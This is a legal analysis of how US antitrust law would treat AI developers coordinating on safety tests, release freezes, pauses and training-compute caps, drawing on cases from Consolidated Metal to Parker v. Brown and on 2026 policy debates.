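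The Supreme Court has since narrowed the rule against boycotts. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), it said that not every joint refusal to deal is illegal per se, and that the cases it had condemned generally involved cutting a competitor off from something it needed to compete. For an AI developer, the equivalent of gas is computing power. Most developers rent at least some of it from a few cloud companies, several of which make or finance AI models themselves. If those companies agreed to host no model that lacked a safety seal, a developer whose model failed the tests might have no practical way to serve customers. It could then make much the same argument as Radiant, especially if a cloud company's own model had passed.

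### Twenty-two months of waiting

The Fifth Circuit's *Consolidated Metal Products, Inc. v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988) is closer to the situation that developers would want to create, in which a product waits for approval while experts study it. Oil producers use sucker rods, steel bars 25 to 30 feet long that they join end to end to work a pump at the bottom of a well. Manufacturers had traditionally forged each rod from a single piece of steel. Consolidated Metal Products found a cheaper method, screwing separate heads onto a steel shaft, and sold nearly 12 million feet of these rods in 1981.

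On June 1 of that year, Consolidated formally applied to the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, for the right to put API's monogram on the rods. A subcommittee of rod buyers thought the rods fell short of the existing specification for tensile strength. API and Consolidated argued all summer, and after Consolidated threatened to sue, API set up a group to consider a revised specification. API approved one in January 1983 and licensed the monogram on April 15. By then the oil boom had collapsed. Consolidated sued a week after it got the license and later told the appeals court that it had gone into receivership.

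The court was prepared to assume that API had no good reason for the delay, and it still ruled against Consolidated without a trial. Consolidated had not shown harm to the market, such as a concerted attempt to reduce output and drive up prices. API's delay did not require anyone to make, sell or buy fewer rods. Consolidated could sell its rods without the monogram, as it did in 1981, and oil producers were free to use them. Consolidated may well have lost sales without API's recommendation, but Section 1 gave it no right to one.

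The court also found little sign of a plot against new designs. The subcommittee that delayed approval of the rods consisted of buyers, who had no reason to block a cheaper product. At the same meeting, it had agreed that another unconventional rod, with welded heads, could meet the specification. If API judged products badly, oil producers who tried unapproved rods would notice and stop relying on the monogram. A manufacturer without the monogram could offer warranties or free samples, or pay another laboratory for tests. The court added that if every mistaken refusal led to a trial, federal judges would become "boards of automatic review" for standards committees, and fear of treble damages would discourage companies from writing useful standards.

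All this helps developers. The 90-day wait under the testing rule looks short beside API's 22 months, and the Fifth Circuit did not require API to justify its pace. But the testing rule goes further than the monogram did, because a developer that has signed it may not release a model until the evaluator has finished. Customers can't choose the untested model in the meantime, so the court's main reason for siding with API does not apply. Justice Brennan noted in *Allied Tube* that concerted efforts to enforce a standard face more rigorous scrutiny than an agreement on its content. Courts can therefore treat the same set of tests quite differently depending on what happens to a model that has not passed.

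| What stands behind the tests | AI example | Closest case | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity only | An evaluator lists the models that passed, and developers may release any model they like. | *Consolidated Metal* | Rule of reason; the plaintiff usually loses. |
| A promise among developers | No participant releases a model until the evaluator has tested it. | *Allied Tube* | Rule of reason, with close attention to who wrote the tests and why. |
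| Refusal to supply | The main cloud companies agree to host no model without the seal. | *Radiant Burners* | Possible condemnation per se. |

Courts are most lenient toward a private standard when companies are free to ignore it, so the version with the least legal risk may also protect people least. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that a voluntary safety code protects the public only as well as its least careful member does, and that nobody can enforce it. The essay therefore calls for enforceable standards under government supervision.

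### What Congress gave standards bodies in 2004

Congress has written part of this tolerance into law. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must judge a qualifying organization's standard-setting work under the rule of reason rather than treat it as illegal per se, including in claims under similar state laws. If the organization notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work and later loses a lawsuit over activity that the notice describes, it pays only the plaintiff's actual damages rather than three times as much.

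To qualify, an organization has to develop voluntary consensus standards through an open process that balances interests, provides due process and appeals, and reaches decisions by consensus. Many engineering societies work this way. A closed working group of three or four AI companies almost certainly doesn't qualify, because users, critics and smaller developers have no vote.

The Act also expressly excludes participating companies from its definition of a standards organization, and a separate provision preserves a participant's full liability if it is in a line of business that the standard is likely to benefit. If customers proved a loss of $10 million from an unlawful standard, an organization that had filed its notice would owe at most $10 million, but a developer that had helped write the standard could owe $30 million. Under the case law, courts usually apply the rule of reason to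 participants anyway, so the main benefit they miss is the lower damages.

Even for a qualifying organization, the Act does not cover agreements that set or restrain prices or divide markets among competitors, or exchanges of information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution that the standard does not reasonably require. These exclusions do not mention output limits, but a developer could hardly use the Act to protect a release freeze. A promise among companies to release nothing before May 30 is not a product standard, and those companies would not be the kind of organization that the Act protects.

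The slow pace of formal standard-setting is another obstacle. The fire protection association revises the electrical code every three years, and in that time frontier developers may release several generations of models. A formal standards body could perhaps agree on how an evaluator should work and how developers should report results, and let the evaluator update individual tests.

### Officials who see no need for an exemption

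After Amodei published his essay in September 2026, several current and former antitrust officials said that antitrust law needed no special exception for AI. A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, collects their remarks. The officials made different claims, though writers often cite them together.

Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, comes closest to the view that shared standards are already lawful. He said on a podcast that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work." He had said something similar in 2024, when The New York Times asked him whether media companies could work together against misinformation. According to Brookings, he answered that the law does not prohibit efforts to improve safety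 "under the right circumstances," and that such efforts need not harm competition. But he also said in 2026 that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products.

Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who now heads the division, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety. He invited any frontier developer with a concrete concern to come to the department and said "they would get a meeting," but he did not say which plans he would approve.

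Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, wrote that existing laws can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and that AI is not exempt from them. If she is right, regulators can already act against a company that sells a dangerous model, so protecting the public does not depend on an agreement among AI companies. Her statement is not about whether two companies may write a safety test together.

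Andrew Ferguson, the current FTC chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," that is, building a barrier to protect established companies from newcomers. He was attacking the request for an exemption and did not say whether the companies' safety work is lawful. Of the four, only Kanter and Woodward spoke about the legality of cooperation, and neither mentioned an agreed limit on pace.

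Woodward alluded to a precedent that gives a better idea of what the agencies would accept. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats, because fear of antitrust claims had kept some companies from sharing it. The agencies wrote that such sharing was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition," since the information is usually very technical and very different from information about current or future prices, output or business plans. An AI developer that discovers a prompt that makes models write working malware could warn its rivals in much the same way.

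Other safety information is harder to separate from business plans. If a developer tells its rivals that its unreleased model can now break into a corporate network unaided, it warns them of a danger but also reveals its progress and perhaps its release timing. The Mondaq analysis treats discussions of model capabilities, training investment, release timing and the pace of innovation as carrying more antitrust risk than the exchange of threat data. A company could reduce the problem by giving the full result to an independent evaluator, which would pass on to rivals only what they need to check their own models.

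According to the analysis, the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. Developers can also use the department's business-review procedure, in which companies describe a plan and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. Judges may find such statements persuasive, but the statements would not block the subscribers' suit in *Buist*.

### A professional code for AI engineers

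Engineers could also set limits through their profession rather than their employers. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, explores whether a professional body could forbid its members from building unsafe AI, much as medical and bar associations set ethical rules. Such a ban would go further than a shared test, and the paper accepts that an agreement among competitors not to make certain products is usually illegal per se. But it argues that the Supreme Court has treated professional self-regulation more leniently in some opinions, such as *California Dental*, which involved a dentists' association.

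To qualify for the rule of reason, a code would have to come from a professional body, have no direct effect on price or the level of output, and be meant to correct a market failure. The paper's example of such a failure is the gap in knowledge between professionals and their clients. A company that buys an AI model can't judge most of what went into its training, just as a patient can't judge a surgeon's technique.

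An association of AI engineers could adopt the safeguard rule as an ethical duty, forbidding members to help release a model with capability X unless it had safeguard Y. The rule would state no price or quantity, and the association could say that it protected clients who could not inspect the model themselves. If the association instead told members to train nothing above 5×10^26 FLOP, a plaintiff would say that this directly set a level of output and so failed the second condition. Even the safeguard rule might not meet the third condition, because many of the people a dangerous model might hurt, such as the victims of a cyberattack, never bought anything from its developer. Economists would also call harm to these people a market failure, but a different one from clients' ignorance about what they are buying.

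AI engineers need no license, and no association can expel them from the profession. The companies developing AI could not make up for this by founding and running their own "professional body", because a court would look at who controlled it.

The paper claims only that there is a "colorable" argument, meaning one plausible enough for a court to consider, against automatically condemning such a code. It does not claim that the code would be legal, survive the rule of reason, or clearly win in court. Citing the paper as proof that engineers may lawfully agree to stop building certain models would be a misreading.

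### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) signed a conduct standard called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, eleven days after the *Buist* plaintiffs filed their complaint. The accord is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. It is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

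Each company commits to four layers of oversight. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and will ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." An internal team will check that these controls work and that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, including a promise to hold meetings and agree on shared safety standards and best practices.

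The four layers set no release dates and do not limit training compute, the number of models or how fast models may improve, so a company could comply with every layer and still release a new model every month. They also do not require the auditor to finish before a release, which makes the accord weaker than the testing rule. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

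A plaintiff challenging the accord could prove an agreement from the signed public document, but would struggle to find any restraint in it. The subscribers in *Buist* have nearly the opposite problem, since they allege a serious restraint but have trouble proving an agreement. Under the accord, buyers still have six separate companies to choose from, each with its own auditor and timetable. Trump's signature gives the companies no antitrust immunity, just as officials' informal approval gave none to the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*, but the companies hardly need immunity for an accord on these terms.

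The regular meetings matter more because the companies have not yet written the standards those meetings will produce. If they agree there on how to measure whether a model can attack a power grid, they are doing what API's committees did. An agreement not to train the next generation of models until the spring would be an output cap, even if the companies called it a best practice.

### Standards that nobody can meet

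A conduct standard that no company can meet stops releases as completely as a freeze. Suppose safeguard Y is proof that no user can ever talk a model into helping with a cyberattack, and no developer knows how to produce such proof. The safeguard rule would then keep every model that reaches X off the market until someone made a scientific breakthrough. If the developers knew this when they signed, a plaintiff would call the clause a release freeze with no end date, and a court might well agree.

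The developers would have one good answer, which is that the safeguard rule still lets them compete on safety. Under a release freeze, a company gains nothing by finishing its safety work early, because it must wait for the agreed date anyway. Under the safeguard rule, the first developer to find a working safeguard may release first. This argument is strongest when the safeguard is difficult but feasible to develop and each developer may choose its own method. It fails if the developers also promise to wait for one another or to stop looking for a safeguard.

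Egg producers have faced a similar problem in court. In the Third Circuit's *In re Processed Egg Products Antitrust Litigation* (2020), buyers alleged that producers had really designed an animal welfare program to reduce the supply of eggs. To be certified, producers had to give each hen more space, and a farmer whose barns were full could do that only by keeping fewer hens or building more barns. The buyers also complained of early slaughter and coordinated exports, and asked the court to condemn the whole scheme per se. The trial judge applied the rule of reason, a jury found for the producers, and the appeals court upheld the result. But in 2023 a jury in Illinois held egg producers liable to several large food manufacturers over many of the same measures and set damages at $17.7 million before trebling. The rule of reason let the producers defend their standard but did not guarantee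 that they would win.

A shortage of evaluators could have a similar effect. If the testing rule names a single evaluator with enough staff to test four models a year, the developers can release only four models a year between them. They could therefore create an unwritten quota by keeping the evaluator small. They could avoid most of this risk by accepting results from any qualified evaluator and by letting a developer release its model if the tests were not complete within a stated time.

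The case for relying on existing law does not extend to agreements on dates. Suppose the established rod manufacturers and Consolidated had agreed in June 1981 that none of them would sell a rod with screwed-on heads before April 1983. Consolidated could have started selling its rods in the same month it actually got the monogram, but oil producers could not have bought them before then. The Fifth Circuit could not have reasoned that the rods remained on sale, and the manufacturers could not have relied on a history of tolerance for technical standards, because the agreement would have contained no technical requirement.

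Standards do contain dates that set when a duty begins. For example, a testing rule might apply only to models released after July 1, so that developers and evaluators have time to prepare. A developer may still release a model on June 30 without the tests or on July 2 with them, and its rivals have no say in that choice.

Developers also could not defend an agreed release date as a way to make Congress act. In *Allied Tube*, Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, rejected the idea that every sincere attempt to influence the government is immune from antitrust liability. Among other things, that rule would let competitors restrict their output to "spur legislative action."

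## The view that coordination on pace needs government permission

Developers who want to slow down together before Congress legislates could ask the government for permission. Writers who recommend this accept that antitrust law treats output caps more harshly than conduct standards, but they think the most valuable slowdowns are output caps, or close enough that a company's lawyers would advise against signing the agreement. On this view, developers could adopt the testing rule now, but a compute cap, a release freeze and probably a shared pause would have to wait for the government's decision.

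Amodei takes roughly this position. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has argued for it in the most detail. He thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

Felstead first argues that a company that pauses alone breaks no antitrust law but achieves little, because another company takes the lead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked all AI developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead's explanation is that none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

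Felstead adopts Anthropic's own conditions for a pause that works. Several well-funded developers in several countries must stop on the same terms and be able to check that the others have stopped. They must also agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Felstead's central point is that these terms would also prove a plaintiff's case, because they establish that an agreement exists and what it requires.

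| Term | Why a pause needs it | What a plaintiff could prove with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | No company wants to stop while its rivals continue. | The companies exchanged promises and did not merely act alike. |
| Notice | The others must know when a model has triggered the pause. | Each company knew when its duty to stop began. |
| Verification | A company could go on training in secret. | The companies carried out the agreement. |
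| Penalties | Cheating would otherwise pay. | The companies regarded the promise as binding. |

The plaintiffs in *Buist* have almost none of this evidence. Developers could make their own pause harder to prove by keeping it vague, but a rival has no reason to stop training in return for a vague promise.

A Section 1 plaintiff must show both that an agreement exists and that it unreasonably restrains trade. Felstead's argument therefore also depends on the claim that a court might classify a pause as an output restriction and condemn it per se. He thinks this risk grows with the strength of the commitment, and he doubts that safety would count as a justification even under the rule of reason. He allows, however, that judges might be more charitable toward a pause that protects outsiders from a catastrophe.

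### Lawful cooperation and the fear of being sued

Most joint safety work is much less drastic than a pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thought that testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and building models for safety research would probably survive a legal challenge, but that companies may avoid even this work because they can't be sure it would.

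Suppose a company's lawyers estimate a 5 percent chance of losing a case in which customers claim $400 million in damages. Once the damages are tripled, the company would owe $1.2 billion if it lost, so the expected cost is $60 million before legal fees. If most of the safety benefit goes to the public, the company has little commercial reason to accept that cost.

There is little evidence that this fear has prevented cooperation. In 2023, Anthropic asked regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination were permissible. In 2025, it and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models, but only those already released. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests the companies may have feared that going further would attract regulators' attention, though a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice equally well.

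Some companies have also gone ahead with cooperation. In April 2026 Anthropic shared a preview of its Mythos model with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others so that they could find and fix security flaws. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, cites a warning that this coalition risked violating Section 1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind later held their safety talks without a waiver. Legal fear has not stopped cooperation in general. It more plausibly deters agreements on pace, against which a lawyer can cite *Socony-Vacuum* and *Board of Regents*.

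### What each form of permission could cover

The word "permission" covers measures of very different strength, from a letter by one agency to an act of Congress.

| Form | Could it cover the testing rule? | Could it cover the compute cap? | Could customers and states still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | Yes | In theory, but approval is very unlikely | Yes |
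| FTC advisory opinion | Yes | In theory, but approval is very unlikely | Yes |
| New collaboration guidelines | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yes, though judges may find the guidelines persuasive |
| Statutory exemption | Yes | Only if Congress includes limits on output | Customers could not sue under federal law; state claims would depend on the wording |
| Statute that imposes the limit | Yes | Yes | They would have no private agreement to attack |

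The Justice Department can answer a request for a business review by saying that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. A favorable answer does not bind the department. But according to its regulation, the department has not brought criminal charges after such an answer when the company had disclosed everything truthfully. That would matter a great deal to executives worried about prison.

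The official who signs the letter may also leave, and a successor may reconsider it. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the head of the Antitrust Division left in February 2026, and President Trump nominated Adam Candeub as a replacement in July.

Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that Woodward, then running the division, said at an event in New York in September that no frontier developer had yet asked to see him. Felstead had offered a possible reason a year earlier, arguing that if the department declined to state its intentions, a company that asked would have described its plan to the people who might prosecute it and be no more certain than before.

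The process can be quick. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer health-related requests within seven days of getting the necessary information. In July 2020 the department cleared several makers of antibody treatments to exchange manufacturing information. But those companies wanted to produce more medicine sooner, while developers requesting a compute cap would be asking to produce less.

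An FTC advisory opinion works similarly and can give slightly firmer protection. The commissioners may withdraw their own opinion, but under the FTC's rules they will not proceed against a company that relied on it in good faith and stops the conduct promptly after the withdrawal. An opinion from the FTC's staff does not bind the commissioners, and neither kind binds the Justice Department. Chairman Ferguson has publicly attacked the request for an exemption, so developers are very unlikely to get a favorable FTC opinion on pace.

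### The missing guidelines

For more than twenty years companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the two agencies issued in April 2000. Under the guidelines, the agencies would analyze a restriction under the rule of reason if it was reasonably necessary to a productive joint project, even if courts usually condemn that type of restriction per se. The agencies also set "safety zones" for collaborations that they would normally not challenge. One covered participants with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered joint research when at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

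An agreement among the leading AI developers would probably have fallen outside both zones, because the participants would be too large and leave too few comparable rivals. The zones also excluded agreements that were illegal per se. Developers who want a compute cap therefore lost little when the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, but those planning joint safety research lost a useful framework.

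*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology policy institute ITIF, lists several reasons the agencies gave for the withdrawal, including that the guidelines had fallen behind the case law and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the statutes. The agencies also said the guidelines did not address fast-changing technologies such as AI. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented.

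In February 2026 the agencies, under new leadership, opened a joint inquiry into replacement guidance. In the Justice Department's announcement, Ferguson said his predecessors had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment." Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) noted that the agencies had not said whether or when they would issue anything. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and in November antitrust experts were still discussing AI guidance as something the agencies might provide.

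Several commenters wanted protection for AI safety work but not for output caps. The Competitive Enterprise Institute proposed a safe harbor for cooperation on safety and security, and endorsed a list of exclusions by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, that begins with naked agreements on price and output. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, wanted the rule of reason and, where appropriate, safe harbors for coordination on standards and safety testing. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) asked for safe harbors for AI evaluation and open standards, but said exchanges about future output and innovation plans should remain "highly suspect." Because a16z invests in startups, it has an interest in strict rules for the largest companies. Still, new guidelines are very unlikely to protect output caps if even the commenters who want safe harbors exclude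 them.

*State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, summarizes a joint comment in which the attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia opposed industry-specific exceptions. They also said that an exchange of information should not get automatic protection just because it passes through an intermediary. Developers therefore could not assume that sending their test results through an independent evaluator would satisfy these attorneys general. The eleven states include California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

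### What the 2014 statement covers

The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity information, which covers technical material such as threat signatures, the internet addresses attacks come from, and defensive measures, remained in place after the withdrawal. It builds on a 2000 business review letter about a plan by electric utilities to share security information. In clearing that plan, the Justice Department relied on the participants' ban on discussing prices, purchasing and future product innovation. An AI company that told its rivals when it would train its next model would be discussing future product innovation.

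Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement therefore does not settle questions of pace. The Competitive Enterprise Institute finds the statement too narrow even for some technical information. Drawing on a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the institute argues that it does not adequately cover jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or data poisoning (attacks that corrupt a model's training data).

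The AI guidance that Woodward said was under consideration in September would update this statement. It could close that gap, but nothing he said suggests that it would let developers agree on a date.

### Exemptions by statute

Agencies can explain how they will use their own discretion, but only Congress can create an exemption from antitrust law. The statute closest to joint AI research is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives research joint ventures much the same protection that Congress extended to standards bodies in 2004. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a participant's products, so it would not cover a release freeze. It also excludes most restrictions on a participant's research outside the venture, which would include a compute cap.

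Felstead proposes an amendment that would cover output limits if the companies could show that the limits were linked to reducing a specific risk and had adopted them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Customers could still sue, but they would have to prove harm to competition and could not collect treble damages.

Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted exchanges of threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law but still forbids companies to exchange information about "future competitive planning." The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing "information or assistance" about risks from frontier models, and would let the Justice Department and the FTC seek injunctions against abuses. The draft would protect a company that warns a rival of a risk or lends it engineers to help fix a flaw.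 It would need additional wording to cover a compute cap, because a promise to stop training is neither information nor, in the ordinary sense, assistance.

Congress has exempted output limits in other industries from antitrust law. Under the Shipping Act, ocean carriers may agree on the number of voyages between ports and the volume of cargo they carry. They file the agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission, and it normally takes effect after 45 days. Customers can't collect antitrust damages over it, but the commission can ask a court to block an agreement that would unreasonably reduce service or raise costs. A similar law for AI would let developers file a compute cap with an agency that had the technical staff to judge it. Such a law would go well beyond the waiver for "safety conversations" that Amodei requested.

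Federal exemptions do not automatically override state antitrust law, so Congress would have to address state claims expressly, as it did in the research act.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides a broad exemption. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for the national defense, and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it during the pandemic to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. It is much harder to say whether a promise to train smaller models helps the national defense, and the president, who has called AI takeover a hoax, would have to approve the plan. Felstead lists Section 708 as a subject for further work.

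### A limit imposed by law

In March 2026 Felstead called a federal law protecting safety cooperation the cleanest solution. By June, writing only about pauses, he said the cleanest solution was a law requiring developers to stop when their models crossed specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, even if they all stop on the same day.

In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program meant to keep raisin prices up. Growers could sell only about 30 percent of their crop through ordinary channels, and the rest went to pools under official control. The Court assumed that the program would have violated the Sherman Act if the growers had arranged it among themselves, but found it lawful because the state had imposed it. The Court added that a state can't protect private companies merely by authorizing them to break the Act, so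 officials have to make the decision themselves.

A statute could impose the compute cap on every developer in the country, including those that would never sign an agreement. It would protect developers from antitrust liability only for conduct it required. If the law capped training at 5×10^26 FLOP and four companies privately agreed to stay below half of that, Section 1 would apply to their agreement.

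The practical drawback of a mandate is the time it would take. Congress would have to define dangerous capabilities itself or authorize an agency to do so, and then keep the definitions current. Felstead considers a mandate the least likely solution in the near term. An exemption might pass more easily because it would force nobody to slow down, but for the same reason it might not produce a slowdown.

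### Experts who prefer guidance to an exemption

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts in November how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities. The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but agency guidance would help. Some respondents thought existing law was enough, and one of these wanted regulation in advance because developers had shown they would not protect the public on their own. Another trusted business review letters more than Congress but had little confidence in the current agencies. At least one was open to an exemption because they thought explicit coordination would otherwise lead down a slippery slope.

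These answers show a range of opinion, but not how common each opinion is among antitrust lawyers. The Chamber chose the experts, did not name them and did not say how many replied. Its second option was "an exemption or guidance," so choosing it did not show which of the two a respondent wanted. Respondents who said the rule of reason could handle "legitimate cooperation" may have been thinking of shared tests. Guidance would be enough for shared tests, but it would not protect a compute cap from a customer's lawsuit.

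### Whether permission would entrench the largest developers

Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies have objected that even Amodei's narrow waiver could strengthen the industry's largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Whether they are right depends on what the waiver would allow. A compute cap that binds only its signatories gives other developers time to catch up. A waiver that let signatories act against outsiders would be a greater threat to newcomers. For example, signatories could refuse to rent computing power to a company that had not passed their tests.

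Congress could therefore exempt only the limits that participants accept for themselves, and leave boycotts and access to computing power under ordinary antitrust law. It could let any developer join, require the agreement to be public, and make the exemption expire after a year or two. These conditions would answer much of the objection about newcomers. They would do less for customers, because the signatories could still agree not to compete on how fast their models improve. An agency would have to decide whether the gain in safety justified the loss of competition, and refuse permission when it did not.

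A government mandate can also entrench large companies, although some critics of an antitrust exemption prefer regulation. If the law capped every training run at 5×10^26 FLOP, a startup with the money for a larger run could not use one to overtake the leaders, who would keep selling their existing models. A private cap among the four largest developers would not stop the startup from doing the larger run.

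## Whether a limit on training compute is a limit on output

Before holding a compute cap illegal per se, a court would have to decide what an AI company's output is. Critics of a slowdown and supporters of government permission tend to treat the cap as a restriction on output, but customers pay to use a finished model, either by subscription or by the token (a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes).

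### Four possible limits

| What the agreement limits | Sample promise | What each developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of use | No Participant shall process more than a set number of tokens a day for customers. | What to train and when to release it |
| Releases | No Participant shall release a new frontier model before the End Date. | How much use of its existing models to sell |
| Capability | No Participant shall release a model that scores above a set level on an agreed index. | How many models to release below that level, and when |
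| Training compute | No Participant shall train a model with more than 5×10^26 FLOP. | Everything that happens after training |

A limit on the volume of use is most like the quota on televised games in *Board of Regents*, because it caps the amount buyers receive. A limit on training compute is the least directly connected to that amount.

Lawyers differ on how early in the making of a product a limit can count as an output restriction. Holland & Knight includes agreements on the "quantity, quality or pace of production," which could cover all four limits. Felstead, in Lawfare, includes limits on a product's development as well as on its production and availability. The Mercatus Center lists output restriction and the suppression of innovation as separate harms. Under this narrower definition, a compute cap might harm competition by suppressing innovation without being an output restriction,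 and would then fall outside the usual list of per se offenses.

### Training and inference

During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, until the model performs well on a huge body of data. Inference is the use of the trained model, and each customer request requires additional computing. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, while inference takes about two per parameter for each token processed.

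Suppose a developer planned to train its next model with 2×10^27 FLOP, but the cap limits it to 5×10^26. That leaves 1.5×10^27 FLOP for other purposes. If the developer's current model uses 250 billion parameters for each token, a 1,000-token answer takes roughly 5×10^14 operations, so the spare computing would cover about three trillion answers. The real number would be lower because chips usually work less efficiently on inference than on training, but many of the same chips can do both. The New Indian Express observed that a data center training a new model looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions.

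A slowdown could therefore increase the supply of existing models. One plan for government regulation, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, relies on this. It would require companies to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power for serving outside customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results. This would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

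A compute cap alone would not make developers use their spare chips this way. They might let rental contracts lapse and keep the savings, much as The American Conservative expects. They might also run more AI systems on their own research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Those chips would serve no customers, but they could help the company find better algorithms and so get more from a capped training run.

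### Potatoes, macaroni and beef

The argument for treating the cap as a supply limit starts from the premise that developers who sign it know roughly how it will limit their models' capabilities. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the resources used in training and a model's performance. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that these laws roughly predict the capabilities a training run will produce.

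Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale and related capability to compute with the equation

C = k ln F + b

C is capability, F is training compute, and b captures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimated value of k is about 0.17. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and improvements in b accounted for about 0.3 of that. The equation gives the other 0.25 if training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, which is consistent with the four- to fivefold annual growth that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports.

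If a cap held F constant, an advance of 0.55 units would take about 22 months instead of 12. This estimate is rough, because Ho and colleagues put the gain at fixed compute anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, which implies a wait of 13 months to five and a half years. The whole range is longer than 12 months, so the subscribers in *Buist* could use such figures to argue that the developers knew their customers would wait longer for better models.

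Competitors have agreed to limit inputs before, and courts have judged those agreements by their purpose or effect rather than their form. In *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. FTC* (1965), a poor harvest had made durum wheat scarce, and manufacturers agreed to make macaroni from equal parts of durum and other wheat. The agreement did not set the price or quantity of macaroni, but the Seventh Circuit upheld the FTC's finding of illegal price fixing because the manufacturers had intended to keep the price of durum down and had done so. A chip maker or cloud company might bring a similar claim against a compute cap, though it would have to show that developers had not used the chips for inference instead.

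In *In re Fresh and Process Potatoes Antitrust Litigation* (2011), buyers alleged that growers had agreed to plant fewer acres and had used satellite images to check on one another. The growers invoked a statute that lets farmers market their crops jointly. A federal judge in Idaho concluded that the statute did not protect agreements on how much to plant, partly because a farmer's freedom to plant more when prices rise protects buyers. He ruled early in the case and did not decide whether the growers had broken the law. The case later settled. The egg buyers who challenged limits on hens similarly linked the number of hens to the supply of eggs.

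The European Court of Justice went further in *Competition Authority v. Beef Industry Development Society* (2008). Ireland's main beef processors had far more slaughtering capacity than they needed. They planned to cut it by about a quarter, and the companies that stayed would pay the others to leave. The remaining plants could still process more cattle, but a higher levy discouraged them from exceeding their usual volume. The Court held that the plan restricted competition by object, even though the processors said their only aim was to make a struggling industry efficient.

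### Why training may be different

Developers can answer that acres and slaughterhouses limit how much food reaches buyers. The closest equivalent in AI is the stock of chips available for inference, and a cap on training compute may increase it. Training resembles research, since it determines how good the next product will be, so a cap on it is more like an agreement among drug companies to limit the size of their laboratories. Article 101 expressly covers such limits on technical development, but American law has no equally clear category for them.

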